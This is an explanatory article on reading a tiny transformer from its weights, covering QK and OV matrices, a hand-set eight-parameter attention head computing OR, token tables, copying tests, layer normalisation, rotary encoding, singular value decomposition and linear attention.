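# Reading a tiny transformer from its weights: composed attention matrices and the parameters that affect the output

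## What does a minimal attention head compute?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs, at each position, scores for what should come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the design for machine translation, and large language models such as GPT-3 have used it since. The attention head is the part of a transformer that carries information from one position to another. Four matrices determine everything a head does. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads, and the four matrices of each head hold about 6.3 million numbers, based on the sizes listed in Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*. A head with only eight numbers can still compute something recognisable, and a person can follow every step by hand.

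The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes each time it runs. Interpretability research, the study of how networks work, can start from either. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) distinguishes activation-based work, which studies how a model responds to inputs, from weight-based work, which inspects the parameters directly.

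### Reading weights and watching activations

Activations depend on the inputs chosen to produce them. PyTorch's *Inside the Matrix* (2023) shows an attention head in GPT-2 processing one passage of 256 tokens. The strong diagonal in the picture means that each position draws mostly on its near neighbours. The article cautions that this is a single sample, and that a full range of inputs might suggest something subtly different. Weights do not depend on the choice of inputs, but a single weight means very little alone because its effect depends on the other weights it multiplies.

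*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares reverse-engineering a transformer to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. As Made of Bugs points out, one can trace a model's execution step by step, seeing every weight and activation, and still not understand the algorithm in terms that help a human predict what the model will do. Reverse-engineering from weights is stricter, because the reader has the program but does not run it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes this as "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation".

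Language models have recently begun trying to read networks from their weights, and their results show that a plausible answer can easily be mistaken for a reading. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small transformers that predict text one character at a time. In all 15 runs, its answer included the head that Kundu's measurements had identified as copying earlier characters. But it also answered "English" in all 15 runs when asked what language the networks had trained on, although one had trained on Python code and another on romanised Japanese. Ahmed scrambled the values inside every weight array of an image classifier, which destroyed its accuracy, and Claude Opus 5.5 still named the original training dataset as its best guess, with 45% confidence. That guess cannot have come from the learned weights, since the scrambling had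 removed what they encoded. This section therefore begins with a head whose arithmetic anyone can check.

### From tokens to an answer

A transformer works on tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. In a language model these are words and pieces of words, though in a toy model they can be single characters. An embedding table stores a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, one token per row. Every formula here treats a token vector $x$ as a row, so a matrix $W$ turns $x$ into $xW$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention. Elhage and colleagues use columns, which transposes each matrix and reverses the order of each product, so their $W_O W_V$ appears here as $W_V W_O$.

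From the embedding onwards, each position in the sequence has a running vector of width $d$, the residual stream. Layers never overwrite it. They compute something from it and add the result, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. A standard transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues leave out the feed-forward layers to get models simple enough to take apart, and they also set aside biases (constants added after a multiplication) and layer normalisation (a rescaling of each vector before a layer reads it). *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the result for a single layer:

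$$x^{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embed}} + x_{\text{pos}} + \sum_{h} \text{out}_h$$

Here $\text{out}_h$ is the contribution of head $h$, and $x_{\text{pos}}$ is a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. Attention on its own does not account for token order, so Vaswani and colleagues added such vectors to the embeddings.

Finally, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ with $d$ rows and one column per vocabulary item converts the vector at each position into scores called logits, one for each token that might come next. The logits at the last position are used to continue the text because they score candidates for the first token after the input. Researchers who want a small transformer to answer a question therefore end the input with a marker such as "=" and read the answer at that position.

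### The head's formula

Let $X$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the residual-stream vectors of an $n$-token input. One attention head then computes

$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V$$

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)$$

$$\text{head}(X) = A\,V\,W_O$$

and the layer adds $\text{head}(X)$ to $X$. The shapes are as follows.

| Symbol | Shape | Contents |
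|---|---|---|
| $X$ | $n \times d$ | one residual-stream vector per token |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | $d \times d_h$ | query, key and value weights |
| $W_O$ | $d_h \times d$ | output weights |
| $Q$, $K$, $V$ | $n \times d_h$ | a query, a key and a value per token |
| $M$ | $n \times n$ | the mask: 0 where attention is allowed, $-\infty$ elsewhere |
| $A$ | $n \times n$ | attention weights, each row adding up to 1 |
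| $\text{head}(X)$ | $n \times d$ | what the head adds at each position |

The head dimension $d_h$ is usually much smaller than $d$. In the original transformer, $d$ was 512 and $d_h$ was 64, with eight heads in each attention layer. Vaswani and colleagues describe the eight results as joined end to end and then multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding up the outputs. One head can therefore be studied separately without approximation, though the other heads also add their outputs to the same stream.

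It helps to follow a single position $i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies every visible token vector $x_j$ by $W_K$ to get keys. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, is the score $s_{ij}$. Softmax converts the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The sum runs over the positions that the mask leaves visible, which in a language model are $i$ itself and those before it. The head then averages the values $x_jW_V$ with these weights, and $W_O$ turns the average back into a vector of width $d$:

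$$\text{head}(X)_i = \Big(\sum_{j} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O$$

Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, because adding the same constant to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The blog post *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* gives examples. Scores of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both give weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so a gap of one leaves the attention spread out. Scores of (10, 0, 0) put more than 0.999 of the weight on the first entry.

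The division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ is meant to help training. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, so wide heads tend to produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients are too small to learn from, and they added the scaling to counteract this. For a head with $d_h = 1$, the divisor is 1 and has no effect.

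Queries and keys affect only the attention weights, while values and outputs affect only what the head moves given those weights. Researchers therefore usually multiply the matrices in pairs, into a QK matrix $W_QW_K^\top$ and an OV matrix $W_VW_O$. Vaswani and colleagues already noticed recognisable patterns in the attention weights of a trained model. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) argues that these weights are the easy part to interpret, since anyone can plot an attention map, whereas the coordinates of a value vector need not correspond to anything a human can name.

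### A head with eight parameters

The weights in the worked example were set by hand, not trained, to illustrate the formula and the ways of analysing it. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes an earlier hand-set model, with one head and width 8, that continues the sequence "aabaab…". It attends equally to the last two tokens, and its values encode "a" as 1 and "b" as −1. The average is therefore 1 after "aa", where "b" must follow, and 0 after "ab" or "ba", where "a" must follow. Ahmed also mentions AdderBoard, a community leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, which includes both trained and hand-coded entries.

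The example head has an easier job. Its input is "a b =", where a and b are bits, and it should compute their OR: 1 if at least one of the bits is 1, and 0 if both are 0. There are three tokens, and their vectors have width $d = 2$:

$$\text{“0”} = (-1,\ 0), \qquad \text{“1”} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{“=”} = (0,\ 1)$$

The first coordinate holds the value of a bit, and the second marks the "=" sign. At "=", the head forms a weighted sum over the tokens. The example has no position vectors, so this sum cannot depend on the tokens' order. That is enough for OR, which treats its two inputs alike, but the head could not compute "a and not b", because "1 0 =" and "0 1 =" need different answers.

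The head dimension is $d_h = 1$, so that each query, key and value is a single number. The weights are

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

which makes eight parameters. The embeddings and the rule for reading the answer are fixed parts of the set-up and do not count towards the eight. That rule looks at the residual stream at "=" after the head has added its output: the answer is 1 if the first coordinate is positive, and 0 otherwise. In effect the unembedding has one column, $(1, 0)^\top$, with a threshold at zero.

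Take the input "1 0 =". The query at "=" is

$$(0,\ 1)\,W_Q = 0 \cdot 5 + 1 \cdot 1.5 = 1.5$$

The keys come from multiplying each token vector by $W_K$. The key for "1" is $1 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot (-2) = 2$, and the keys for "0" and "=" are both −2. Multiplying each key by the query gives the scores 3, −3 and −3. The "=" sign comes last, so the mask removes none of the three scores before the softmax. Their exponentials are 20.086, 0.050 and 0.050, which add up to 20.185. Dividing by that sum gives attention weights of 0.9951, 0.0025 and 0.0025, so nearly all the attention goes to the token "1".

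The values come from $W_V$ in the same manner: 2 for "1", −2 for "0" and 0.5 for "=". Their weighted average is

$$0.9951 \cdot 2 \;+\; 0.0025 \cdot (-2) \;+\; 0.0025 \cdot 0.5 \;\approx\; 1.986$$

Multiplying this by $W_O$ gives the head's output, $(1.986,\ -7.946)$. Adding the output to the vector already at "=", $(0,\ 1)$, leaves $(1.986,\ -6.946)$ in the residual stream. The first coordinate is positive, so the answer is 1, which is correct.

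For the input "0 0 =", all three keys are −2, so the scores are equal and softmax gives each token a third of the attention. The average value is $(-2 - 2 + 0.5)/3 = -1.17$, and the answer is 0. The remaining inputs can be worked out the same way.

| Input | Scores at "=" | Attention weights at "=" | First coordinate | Answer | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 = | −3, −3, −3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −1.17 | 0 | 0 |
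| 0 1 = | −3, 3, −3 | 0.0025, 0.9951, 0.0025 | 1.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 = | 3, −3, −3 | 0.9951, 0.0025, 0.0025 | 1.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 = | 3, 3, −3 | 0.4994, 0.4994, 0.0012 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |

The table covers all four possible inputs, so it establishes what the head does, but not which of the head's eight numbers are responsible. The full matrix calculation also produces outputs at the positions of the two bits, but a single-layer model doesn't use them.

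## Which of the four matrices can be multiplied together exactly?

The query matrix can be multiplied exactly with the key matrix, and the value matrix with the output matrix. Both products follow directly from the head's formula. Softmax is applied between the two pairs, so a product that combines matrices from both pairs leaves out softmax and can only approximate the head.

### The QK and OV matrices

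Before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key:

$$q_i k_j^\top = (x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^\top = x_i\,W_QW_K^\top\,x_j^\top$$

Queries and keys appear nowhere else in the formula, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the head only through their product, the QK matrix $W_{QK} = W_QW_K^\top$. Two heads with different query and key matrices but the same product attend identically on every input. For example, doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged.

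On the value side, the head averages the value vectors and then multiplies the average by $W_O$. Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so $W_O$ can move inside it:

$$\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_jW_V\Big)W_O = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\,(W_VW_O)$$

The product $W_{OV} = W_VW_O$ is the OV matrix. For a whole sequence, the head's output is $A\,X\,W_{OV}$. $A$ mixes positions from the left, $W_{OV}$ acts on each token's vector from the right, and the two multiplications can be done in either order. Elhage and colleagues draw from this form their main observation about attention heads, that the choice of tokens to move information from is separate from what the head reads there and how it writes it.

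Both products are $d \times d$ matrices, but their rank, the number of independent directions they can pass on, is at most $d_h$. Multiplying $x$ by $W_Q$ leaves only $d_h$ numbers, and no later multiplication can restore what was lost. In the original transformer, with $d = 512$ and $d_h = 64$, a QK matrix has 262,144 entries but at most 64 independent rows, while $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together hold only 65,536 numbers. The multiplied matrices are useful for analysis, but running a model with them would be "horribly inefficient", as Elhage and colleagues put it.

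For the example head the products are

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -10 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -8 \\ 0.5 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Since $d_h = 1$, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ both have rank one. The bottom row of $W_{QK}$ is 0.3 times its top row, and the bottom row of $W_{OV}$ is 0.25 times its top row.

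Each row of $W_{QK}$ corresponds to a coordinate of the querying token, and each column to a coordinate of the token it might attend to. The vector for "=" is $(0, 1)$, so a query from "=" uses only the bottom row, $(3, -3)$. Its score for any token is three times that token's first coordinate minus three times its second, which gives −3 for "0", 3 for "1" and −3 for "=", as in the worked calculation. The top row of $W_{OV}$ corresponds to the coordinate that holds a bit's value, so a bit that receives all the attention from "=" adds twice its value to the first coordinate at "=" and −8 times its value to the second.

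### Tables with a row for every token

The coordinates of the example head have meanings because they were assigned by hand. Training assigns none. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and the model would behave exactly as before. A single entry of a trained $W_{QK}$ therefore has no meaning by itself. Tokens do have meanings, so the remedy is to carry the multiplication through to the vocabulary at both ends. With $E$ for the embedding table, one token vector per row, and $W_U$ for the unembedding, the two tables are

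$$E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

For the example head, the first table has a row for each querying token and a column for each token it might attend to:

| Query | Key "0" | Key "1" | Key "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0" | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| "1" | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| "=" | −3 | 3 | −3 |

Each row of the QK table contains one query's scores for the tokens it could attend to. Softmax depends only on the gaps within a row. The gap of 6 in the "=" row means that a "1" gets $e^6 \approx 403$ times the attention of a "0". Each query's attention sums to 1, so the 10 in the top row does not mean that "0" attends to anything more than "=" attends to "1". Entries for different queries are not comparable, and Elhage and colleagues list the lack of a clearly right way to normalise them as an unsolved technical problem.

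Each row of the OV table gives one token's effect on the output scores if that token receives all the attention. The example head has one output score, so its OV table has one column, with −2 for "0", 2 for "1" and 0.5 for "=". These three numbers and the "=" row of the QK table are enough to recompute all four of the head's answers.

### Direct and attention paths

The tables completely describe a one-layer model that has no feed-forward layer, apart from what normalisation and position add. Elhage and colleagues show this by multiplying out the whole model into a sum in which every term is one route from input tokens to output scores. Let $T$ be a matrix with one row per position, holding a 1 in the column of that position's token and 0 elsewhere, so that $X = TE$. Then

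$$\text{logits} = T\,(E\,W_U) + \sum_h A^h\,T\,(E\,W_{OV}^h\,W_U)$$

The term $E\,W_U$ is the direct path. It carries a token's own vector to the output without passing through any head, so it can only encode which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". In the example, the direct path at "=" contributes $(0,1)\cdot(1,0) = 0$, so the whole answer comes through attention.

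Each head adds an attention path involving three tokens: an earlier source token, the present token, and a candidate next token. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram. The QK table determines how strongly the present token attends to the source, and the OV table determines how the source changes each candidate's score. The softmax inside $A^h$ is the only nonlinear step, so with the attention weights held fixed at their values from one run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

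Splitting the work between two tables causes errors in trained models. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK table can link "keep" with "in" and "at", and the OV table can link "keep" with "mind" and "bay", but no entry in either table involves all three words. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the tables of their one-layer models.

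The two matrices are algebraically independent, but this does not mean that training uses them independently. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary experiments on an 18-layer model, in which they trained replacement components that learned jointly what information moves and how it moves. Over most of the range tested, these matched or outperformed components that could not adapt what they moved to how it moved. The researchers conclude that what moves and how it moves are probably coupled in trained models. They also found many attention patterns spread over several heads, so the tables for any single head would show only part of each pattern.

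Including position requires more tables, but they are still exact. If each vector is a token embedding plus a position vector, $x = e + p$, the score expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The OV side also needs a table of what each position vector contributes when attended to. Elhage and colleagues avoided that extra OV table by adding position vectors only to the inputs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

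### A test for copying

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read. Searching for the largest entries finds interesting cases but doesn't summarise the table. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked for a single number that would detect copying, the behaviour they saw most often, in which a head attends to a token and raises the probability of that token coming next.

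The researchers used eigenvalues to identify heads that copy. A combination of tokens $v$ is an eigenvector of the table $M = E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if $vM = \lambda v$. When $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the scores of the same combination, so its tokens raise one another's scores. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model, the eigenvalues were positive enough for the researchers to count the head as copying, which agreed with their inspection of the tables. Calculating the eigenvalues takes little compute despite the table's size. Because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, one can multiply the factors in the other order and work with a $d_h \times d_h$ matrix.

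A table with only positive eigenvalues can still contain tokens that lower their own score. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's score by 1. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 3, so positive eigenvalues show that tokens raise their own scores on average, but not that every token does. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this and call the test strong evidence but not proof. They considered other measures, such as how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's, but thought none fully robust. They also mention heads in somewhat larger models that copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words, which is copying in some sense but not of individual tokens.

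For the example head, the test gives different results on the bare matrix $W_{OV}$ and on the token table. Both eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ are 0, which suggests no copying. Suppose we replace the threshold rule with an unembedding whose columns are $(-1, 0)$ for "0", $(1, 0)$ for "1" and $(0, 0)$ for "=". Picking the token with the highest score gives the same answers as the threshold rule. The token table then has one nonzero eigenvalue, 4, so the head counts as copying bits. The results differ because the diagonal of $W_{OV}$ includes the −2 by which the second coordinate acts on itself, and the output never uses that coordinate.

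### Token tables in deeper models

A head in a later layer receives a residual stream that contains the token embeddings plus the outputs of every earlier layer. For such a head, the table $E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$ is exact only for the path from a token's embedding through this head to the output, so it might not resemble what the head does when the model runs.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, tried to extend the tables to every parameter of a full-sized model. Multiplying a residual-stream vector $x$ by $W_U$ gives vocabulary scores, and multiplying those scores by a matrix $U'$ with $W_UU' = I$ recovers $x$ exactly. Inserting $W_UU'$ on both sides of $W_{QK}$ therefore leaves the attention score unchanged and expresses it as an interaction between vocabulary items, even in a late layer. But people read only the top few vocabulary scores, and these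 represented the vector poorly when $U'$ was a true inverse. Dar and colleagues used the transposed embedding matrix instead, which keeps the lists readable, but the identity no longer holds exactly. They worked mainly on GPT-2 medium and left out biases and layer normalisation.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, checked such tables against running models. They went back to $E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$ and scored each head on 20 relations, such as country to capital. A head's score is the share of known pairs for which the second word is among the highest entries in the first word's row, usually the top 10, or the top 25 for models with a larger vocabulary. They then ran Llama-3.1 8B on short prompts containing the first word and measured how often each head promoted the second. For most relations the two scores correlated at 0.7 or higher.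 The correlation was 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.36 for a word's last letter when the head could draw on the rest of the prompt. In one test, switching off the heads that scored highest for capitals cut a model's accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero, while switching off random heads left it at 95%.

So the tables can predict a good deal about heads in deep models, though this had to be established by experiment and varies with the relation. It also matters which entries we look at, because embeddings differ in length and a token with a long embedding produces large entries whatever the head does. Elhelo and Geva corrected for this by first picking the tokens whose vectors $W_{OV}$ stretches most relative to their original length. In GPT-2 XL, the overlap between this selection and the table's largest entries averaged only 1% of the two sets combined.

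### Biases

The formula so far has no biases, although many models add a constant vector to each query, key and value. With $q_i = x_iW_Q + b_Q$ and $k_j = x_jW_K + b_K$, the score has four terms:

$$q_ik_j^\top = x_iW_QW_K^\top x_j^\top + x_iW_Qb_K^\top + b_QW_K^\top x_j^\top + b_Qb_K^\top$$

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, collect all four into one larger matrix by putting a constant coordinate in front of every token vector, so that $x$ becomes $[1, x]$:

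$$\begin{pmatrix} b_Qb_K^\top & b_QW_K^\top \\ W_Qb_K^\top & W_QW_K^\top \end{pmatrix}$$

The result is still exact, with rank at most $d_h$. Two of the four terms contain $b_K$, and neither depends on $j$. They add the same amount to every score of a given query, so they cancel in the softmax and the key bias has no effect on attention.

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its value bias contributes $b_VW_O$ to the output whatever the head attends to. This term becomes one extra row of the OV matrix. The output bias belongs to the whole layer, not to any one head. Ahmad and colleagues divide it equally among the heads, which gives the right total for the layer but is an arbitrary choice for each head.

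### Layer normalisation

Most transformers normalise each residual-stream vector before a layer reads it:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, and so is multiplying by $\gamma$, so both can be merged into $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The vector $\beta$ acts as a bias. Only the division by $\sigma$ resists, because $\sigma$ has to be computed afresh for every vector. With $W'_{QK}$ for the merged matrix and biases left aside, the score becomes

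$$\frac{x_i\,W'_{QK}\,x_j^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The query's $\sigma_i$ multiplies all scores in a row by the same factor and makes the attention sharper or flatter. The keys' $\sigma_j$ differ from token to token and can change which token gets the highest score.

In the first layer of a model whose residual stream holds only token embeddings, this is harmless. Normalising every row of the embedding table in advance, as Elhage and colleagues did for their one-layer models, makes the QK table exact again. In later layers, $\sigma$ depends on everything earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a variable weight on each path, so paths through different sets of layers are hard to compare.

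Dar and colleagues justified leaving out normalisation by saying that it changes only a vector's magnitude, not its direction. That is a reasonable argument when reading one row of an OV table, since a common factor does not change the order of the entries, but a weak one for claims about how much a head contributes. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error in GPT-2 Small. They calculated each head's direct contribution to the correct token's score twice, once with the final $\sigma$ held at its recorded value and once by removing the head's output and recomputing $\sigma$. Over 1,000 sequences, the results differed on average by 49% of the true effect (95% interval 30% to 66%).

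The same researchers also replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average in one normalisation step at a time, training the model a little further after each replacement. This reduced the discrepancy to exactly zero because the normalisation steps became linear. The altered GPT-2 models predicted text nearly as well as the originals on most data, though on one unfiltered dataset the largest model failed badly on a very small number of sequences. However, an altered model's weights differ from the original's, so reading them describes the altered model exactly but the original only approximately.

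### Rotary position encoding

Many current language models put position into neither the embeddings nor the residual stream. They rotate queries and keys. Rotary encoding groups the $d_h$ coordinates of a query or key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. In the usual setting the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the others turn progressively more slowly. When a rotated query meets a rotated key, only the difference between the two rotations remains. *AdaRoPE*, a paper on varying these rotations between heads, writes out the resulting score, which in row-vector form is

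$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,W_Q\,R_{j-i}\,W_K^\top\,x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between the two positions. The rotation sits between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, so the head has a separate QK matrix for every distance. Each one is exact and has rank at most $d_h$. If all the speeds are zero, as *AdaRoPE* (2026) notes, every $R$ is the identity and the single product comes back. The OV matrix is unaffected. The example head could not use rotary encoding at all, because with $d_h = 1$ there is no pair of coordinates to rotate.

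The matrices for different distances are not necessarily weaker copies of one another. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that for any query and any chosen distance, some key receives the most attention at exactly that distance. For example, suppose that in a single pair of coordinates, a query and a key point one radian apart, and each token of distance closes the angle between them by half a radian. They line up at a distance of two tokens, where the score is higher than at zero or one.

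In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a trained four-layer language model into rank-one parts and calculated how strongly each query part interacts with each key part at each distance. In several heads, one pair interacted most strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. Removing its query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. The same query part interacted most strongly at longer distances with another key part, which was active on punctuation and line breaks. Other pairs showed no dependence on distance. A QK table calculated without the rotation would be correct only for those pairs.

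### Singular value decomposition

Token tables are one way to make a $d \times d$ matrix readable. Singular value decomposition is another, and it needs no vocabulary. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. For the OV matrix,

$$x\,W_{OV} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x \cdot u_k)\,v_k$$

The vectors $u_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ (unrelated to the $\sigma$ of layer normalisation) are positive and are ordered from largest to smallest. Each piece measures how far $x$ points along $u_k$ and writes that amount, scaled by $\sigma_k$, along $v_k$. For the QK matrix, each piece multiplies a measurement of the querying token by a measurement of the attended token. A head has at most $d_h$ pieces.

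Each matrix of the example head has one piece. For $W_{OV}$, the singular value is 8.5, the input direction is $(0.970, 0.243)$ and the output direction is $(0.243, -0.970)$, so most of what the head writes is in the second coordinate, which the rule for reading the answer ignores. A large singular value shows that a matrix writes a lot in some direction, but not whether anything later uses it.

Ahmad and colleagues trained a scaling factor between 0 and 1 for each singular direction. They rewarded factors that kept the model's predictions close to the original while shrinking as many directions as possible. On standard test tasks, such as working out which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object, a small subset of directions was enough to preserve the predictions. Earlier work had described some heads as having the single job of copying a name to the output, but these heads performed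 several overlapping functions along different directions. Some directions remained hard to interpret.

Interpreting directions one at a time is safe only if their singular values are well separated. Suppose two pieces have the same singular value $\sigma$. Their joint contribution is $\sigma\,(u_1^\top v_1 + u_2^\top v_2)$, and it stays the same if one turns $u_1$ and $u_2$ within their plane by any angle and turns $v_1$ and $v_2$ by the same angle. Every such turn gives an equally valid decomposition, and which one a program returns is an accident of the computation. With nearly equal values the directions are determined in principle, but tiny changes in the weights can swing them round:

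$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.99 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices differ by at most 0.01 in any entry, and both have singular values 2.01 and 1.99, but the singular directions of the left-hand matrix lie along the axes while those of the right-hand matrix lie at 45 degrees to them. Before interpreting a single direction, it is therefore important to check how close its singular value is to the neighbouring ones. When the values are close, only the plane that the directions span is a stable property of the head.

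## When do the QKV and QKVO products describe the head?

The QKV and QKVO products combine weight matrices from both sides of the softmax. They can describe a head when its attention is nearly uniform, or when its context is very long and the token vectors in it follow a Gaussian distribution. In both cases the product has to include the covariance of the token vectors, so the weights alone do not determine it. The example head meets neither condition, but a table with two numbers per token describes it exactly.

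### Definitions

Elhage and colleagues introduced the QK and OV matrices in 2021, and the pair is now standard in the field. Bushnaq and colleagues still treat $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as one QK matrix inside the softmax. No comparable convention seems to exist for a product of three or four matrices, so "effective QKV" and "effective QKVO" need a definition wherever they appear.

Similar names already refer to several different things. In GPT-2-style code, such as that in *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, "qkv" means the output of one wide matrix that computes queries, keys and values side by side. This computation doesn't multiply key weights by value weights. *QKVA grid* (2022), a paper on attention in image models, multiplies $QK^\top V$ without softmax, but the three factors are activations for one input, not weights. *Some Structures in Transformer Architectures* (Menon, 2025) defines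 an "effective output-value weight", which is the OV matrix applied separately at every position.

The definitions here start from the tokens in the context. Let $m$ be the mean of the $n$ token vectors that the head can attend to, and let $S$ be their covariance:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j - m)^\top (x_j - m)$$

The QKV product is $W_QW_K^\top S\,W_V$, a $d \times d_h$ matrix. Multiplying it by $W_O$ gives the QKVO product, which is $d \times d$. The plain versions leave out $S$, so they contain only weights.

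### What stands between the key and value matrices

$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are both $d \times d$, so a program can multiply them without an error, but they are different kinds of object. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists the QK matrix as a bilinear form, which takes two vectors and returns a number, and the OV matrix as an operator, which turns one residual-stream vector into another.

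The QK matrix scores a pair of vectors, and the plain product supplies only one of them. For a querying token $x$, the vector $x\,W_{QK}$ gives the direction in which another token's vector must point to get a high score. Multiplying $x\,W_{QK}$ by $W_{OV}$ gives what the head would write if it attended fully to a token with exactly that vector, but the context may contain no such token.

The full formula shows what the plain product skips. Without a mask, the head computes

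$$\text{head}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,W_QW_K^\top\,X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) X\,W_VW_O$$

The head's formula has the tokens, then the softmax, then the tokens again between $W_K^\top$ and $W_V$. The softmax makes each attention weight depend on every visible token, because all their scores enter the denominator. Without the softmax, $X^\top X$ would still sit between the two matrices.

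### Linear attention

Some models do remove it. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) describes linear attention as self-attention with the softmax replaced by a mean. The head multiplies each value by its raw score and averages the results. (An earlier version by Katharopoulos and colleagues also applies a fixed nonlinear transformation first.) Matrix multiplication can then be regrouped freely, and the head becomes

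$$\text{head}_{\text{lin}}(X) = \frac{1}{n\sqrt{d_h}}\;X\,W_QW_K^\top\,(X^\top X)\,W_VW_O$$

This is exact for a linear head. With a mask, each position has its own $X^\top X$, which includes only the tokens visible from that position. All tokens are visible from the last position, so its $X^\top X$ is unchanged.

The regrouping is also why people build such models. The $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $W_K^\top (X^\top X) W_V$ is the same for every query, so a program can compute it once. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) explains that the amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the context, not its square, and cites studies in which linear attention performed comparably to softmax. However, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) describes softmax attention as significantly stronger in practice, particularly at extracting the structure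 of a task from a long prompt.

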